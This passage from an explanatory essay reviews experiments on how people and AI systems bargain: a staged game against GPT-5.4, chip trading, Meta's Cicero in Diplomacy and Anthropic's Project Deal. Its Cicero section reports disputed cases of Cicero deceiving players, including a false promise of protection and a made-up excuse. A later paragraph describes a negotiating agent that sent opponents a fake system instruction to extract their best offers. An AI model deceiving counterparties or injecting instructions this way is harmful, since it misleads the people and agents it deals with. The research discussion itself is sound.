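No machine took part, so bad bargaining by machines can't explain why these players earned less. People may have expected an AI to settle for less, or thought that it deserved less, and the experiment can't separate the two. Either way, a machine starts at a disadvantage when people know it is a machine, and a calculation based only on the rules would miss that disadvantage.

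### Three stages against a language model

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain with a real machine. Two players, here called Anna and Ben, divide 100 points in up to three stages. Anna makes the offer in stages one and three, and Ben in stage two. Each delay multiplies the value of Anna's points by 0.6 and Ben's by 0.4. If Ben refuses the last offer, both get nothing.

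Backward induction starts with stage three, where Anna can keep practically all 100 points. After two delays, they are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 to her, so in stage two Ben must offer her 60, which is worth 60 × 0.6 = 36. He keeps 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to him. In stage one, Anna therefore only has to offer him 16, and she keeps 84.

| Stage | Who makes the offer | Offer | What the proposer keeps | Value to Anna | Value to Ben |
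|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Anna | almost 0 | 100 | 36 | almost 0 |
| 2 | Ben | 60 | 40 | 36 | 16 |
| 1 | Anna | 16 | 84 | 84 | 16 |

Fu and colleagues recruited 78 participants in Osaka in March 2026. A third of them bargained with each other, and the rest with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that received the rules but no advice on strategy. Everyone played ten rounds in randomly assigned roles, and one round, drawn at random, determined their pay.

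For half of the people who faced the AI, its points were worth nothing to anyone. In the other half, each participant had a 50 percent chance of being paid for the points an AI agent had earned against somebody else instead of for their own. Taking points from the AI could therefore reduce another participant's pay.

| | Against people | Against the AI | Against the AI when its earnings might go to a person |
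|---|---|---|---|
| People's average first offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among people's 130 first offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| First offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| People's average earnings as Anna | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average earnings as Ben | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

Almost nobody made the equilibrium offer of 16. People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered other people, which Fu and colleagues attribute to weaker social preferences. People who faced the AI were also somewhat more likely to say they were looking for the lowest offer it would accept, so some of the difference may be strategic.

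People playing Anna earned about 5 points more against the AI than against other people because they always reached a deal with the AI, while 11 of the 130 pairs of people ended with nothing. In the pairs that agreed, Anna averaged 56.1 points, almost exactly what people playing Anna earned against the AI. Lower offers helped people when the AI accepted, but it refused about one in six, and the resulting delays cancelled the gain.

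### What the machine would accept

Fu and colleagues separately gave the AI every possible first offer 100 times. When it refused, it usually offered Anna 60 points, worth 36 to her after the delay. If she always takes that counteroffer, we can calculate her average earnings from the acceptance rates.

| Anna's first offer | How often the AI accepted | Anna's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very rarely | Little more than 36 |
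| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |
| 50 | Practically always | 50.0 |

The best offer is in the mid to high thirties and earns about 61 points. The equilibrium offer would earn little more than half of that. People's average offer of 38.2 was close to the best one, so they probably lost points mainly because their offers varied so much.

In 40 of 41 cases, the AI's counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had just refused. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern in people. But being known for refusing low offers can benefit a bargainer, just as a temper can benefit Frank's tenant.

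When the AI played Anna, it offered exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 games. Ben can't gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to him in the next stage. Yet about one in seven people refused when the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone, and all of them then asked for a division worth less than the offer they had refused. Nearly everybody accepted in the later rounds, so most of these refusals seem to have come from inexperience or anger that faded.

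The AI's explanations for offering 40 were mostly about getting the other side to accept, and rarely about fairness. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found something similar in the ultimatum game, where language models' seemingly altruistic offers reflected the risk of refusal. One of GPT-5.4's explanations also mistakenly skipped stage two, where Ben makes the offer. It put his best alternative at 16 points, because all 100 points would be worth only 16 to him in stage three, and this figure matches the equilibrium only by coincidence.

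In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 98 percent of low offers when the AI's earnings might go to a person. This is more striking because participants' own points counted only half of the time, so they gave up less by refusing. A company might therefore gain by pointing out that its bargaining agent works for somebody. However, people in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment treated an AI no better when they knew it represented a person, and Fu and colleagues had only 26 people in each condition.

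### Trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared bargaining styles in a three-player game. Each player starts with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has a private value for every other color, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns proposing trades, three times each, and earn the increase in the value of their chips.

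Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both Anna and Ben, while a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Anna and 90 cents to Ben. If Ben gives Anna three green chips for three blue ones, he gains $1.20 and she gains 90 cents. If he gives her only two green chips for the three blue ones, he gains $1.70 and she still gains 40 cents. But Ben doesn't know what blue chips are worth to Anna, so he can't be sure that she will accept the second trade.

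In the experiment, 216 people played for money. The researchers then reran the same games with two language models from 2024 and with Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values other players might have and how likely each is. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and after each response it removes any values the response contradicts.

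| Players | Share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Asks for more chips than it offers, and others often refuse |
| People | 54–69% | Offers about as many chips as it asks for |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Often offers more chips than it asks for, and others usually accept |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Often offers more chips than it asks for |

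People played only with people, and each kind of program played only with copies of itself, so these results don't show who would beat whom. The percentages measure how much a whole group gained from trading, not how much one player took from another.

The Bayesian agents might do much worse against people. They assume that a player accepts any trade that benefits her, which is true of the other Bayesian agents. But a person may refuse a profitable trade because it seems unfair. The agent would then conclude that she values the chips differently and remove her true values from its list.

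The language models might also behave differently with people. They played only against other generous models, so we don't know how they would respond to a person who kept asking for more. Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding opponents could exploit the models' offers of five chips for one.

In *Haggling with a bot*, Chen and Huang (2026) had people bargain with language models. According to Fu and colleagues, people played retailers who negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with a model acting as the supplier. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between people. But the models got higher prices when retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers. Perhaps people found it harder to work out the right price when they had to allow for unsold stock, and did worse without the chance to argue their case in words.

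### Cicero

The best-known contest in which a machine and people could negotiate took place in 2022, when researchers at Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online league for Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which players make promises in private and then all move at once. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

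The league allowed only five minutes for negotiation in each round, which suits a program that can write to six people at once. Cicero's opponents ranged from casual players to experts. Its results therefore show that it was much better than the average player in a fast league, but not that it could beat the best players when they have days to talk.

Meta's researchers had earlier tried to train a Diplomacy program by self-play, the method that had worked in poker. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA without any human games. It was better than people at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player version without messages, it learned a style of play incompatible with that of programs trained on human games.

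In a game that rewards cooperation, copies of one program can settle on conventions that people don't share, perhaps about when an ally should offer support or how large a betrayal justifies revenge. A program trained to play the ultimatum game only against copies of itself could learn that offering a cent is enough. More self-play wouldn't fix this, because the program already plays well with its copies and never plays against a person who refuses such an offer.

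A program that only imitates human play doesn't do well either, because it repeats human mistakes and people can manipulate it with words. For example, in the games it learned from, players who got messages thanking them for agreeing to withdraw usually did withdraw. So the program might withdraw when it gets such a message, even if it never agreed to.

### Planning around human habits

Cicero combined the two approaches. Its designers first trained a model on human games to predict what a person would do in a given position, after a given conversation. The planner then looked for better moves but paid a penalty for departing from that prediction. It chose each option *a* with a probability proportional to

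*h*(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where *h*(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose the option, *Q*(*a*) is its expected value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a very large λ, the formula reproduces human play. With a very small one, it picks the most profitable option almost regardless of what people do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in some position attack their ally 10 percent of the time and support him otherwise, and that attacking is worth 0.1 more than supporting him.

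| λ | Probability of attacking the ally |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 94% |

Cicero used this method both to predict the other players' moves and to choose its own. It modelled them as pursuing their interests in a recognizably human way, so it could look for a good response to those predictions instead of to an equilibrium that nobody else was playing. A language model turned the resulting plans into messages, and filters removed any that made no sense or would reveal too much.

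The same researchers showed that this kind of planning works even without conversation. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of a program called Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games.

Cicero may therefore have won mainly through good tactics. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the 2024 study that had players label their lies, similarly found over two dozen games that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was weak at persuasion and deception. Predicting people's moves well seems to have mattered more for winning than skill at changing their minds.

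### Whether Cicero deceived people

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful. They trained its language model to write messages that matched planned moves, and during play the model was given the moves Cicero planned to make at that point. The researchers accepted that the messages could reveal Cicero's plans to an opponent.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute that description in *AI deception*. In one game, Cicero played France and arranged with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, after a technical failure took it offline, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

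Part of the dispute concerns broken promises. Cicero kept revising its plans, so it could make a promise that matched its current plan and then change the plan a few minutes later. Players in the lie-labeling experiments would not have counted such a promise as a lie. The North Sea messages are harder to excuse this way, because Cicero had already arranged the attack when it offered protection.

The rest of the dispute is about what "deception" means, which makes no difference to the losses of a player who trusted Cicero and lost territory. Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. By that definition, a program can deceive without intending to, even if its designers wanted it to be honest. If deception requires a plan to create a false belief, the evidence that Cicero deceived people is weaker,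 because its planner chose moves and did not search for useful lies.

### After Cicero

Later work on Diplomacy has mostly matched programs against other programs. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a language model with additional training beat Cicero's strategic component in the version of the game without messages, using about 1.5 percent as much training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets language models play the full game, including messages, without special training. Neither paper shows how well a recent language model would play against people.

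Language models have also begun to bargain with each other on people's behalf. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes how each participant first told Claude what to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style to bargain. The agents then made all the deals, and the participants met at the end to exchange the goods.

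Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, two of which mixed a stronger model, Opus 4.5, with a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that sellers using Opus got $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers using it paid $2.45 less. These differences were fairly large, given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

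People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, and people with the stronger agent rated theirs at 4.05. Somebody who gets $38 for a broken bicycle can't see what another agent would have got for it. An opponent with a better agent may therefore not provoke the anger that protects people in the ultimatum game.

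Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLM Rationalis?* that better models are not better negotiators, which seems to contradict Project Deal. But they tested only small models, and each one bargained over a house with a copy of itself. A better seller therefore faced a better buyer, so the price is a poor measure of skill.

A much larger competition tested which instructions make a good negotiating agent. According to the press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026), people from more than 40 countries designed agents that held over 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. One agent instructed to care only about winning often failed to reach a deal because the others walked away. Another did well by being warm while trying to get as much as possible.

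The risk of refusal therefore limits how much a negotiator can demand, even when both sides are machines. But the competition doesn't show that warmth would work as well on people. Another successful agent sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction and asked them to list their offers, including the best one they would make. Few people would fall for that, so an agent's success against other agents doesn't reliably predict how it would do against people.

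### The missing experiments

No published experiment seems to have matched people against a current frontier model in a bargaining game for money, with the model instructed to earn as much as it can. Fu and colleagues come closest, but their model had no such instruction and is no longer among the strongest. It also nearly always offered 40 points, so we don't know how many people would have accepted 30 or 20.

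Having people and programs trade chips in mixed groups would answer the question that Qian and colleagues' experiment leaves open. Research on Diplomacy still lacks a league in which recent language models play experienced people at a slower pace. It should also vary whether people know which players are machines. Cicero's opponents did not know it was a machine, and Godazgar and colleagues' results suggest that they might have treated it worse if they had.

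Evidence from real markets is also scarce. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a registered trial led from Hunan University, covers 2,000 contacts between buyers and real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Its main measures are whether bargaining succeeds and how far the price falls. The registry still lists the trial as ongoing. Because the trial tests AI as an assistant to human buyers, it won't show how well a machine bargains on its own.
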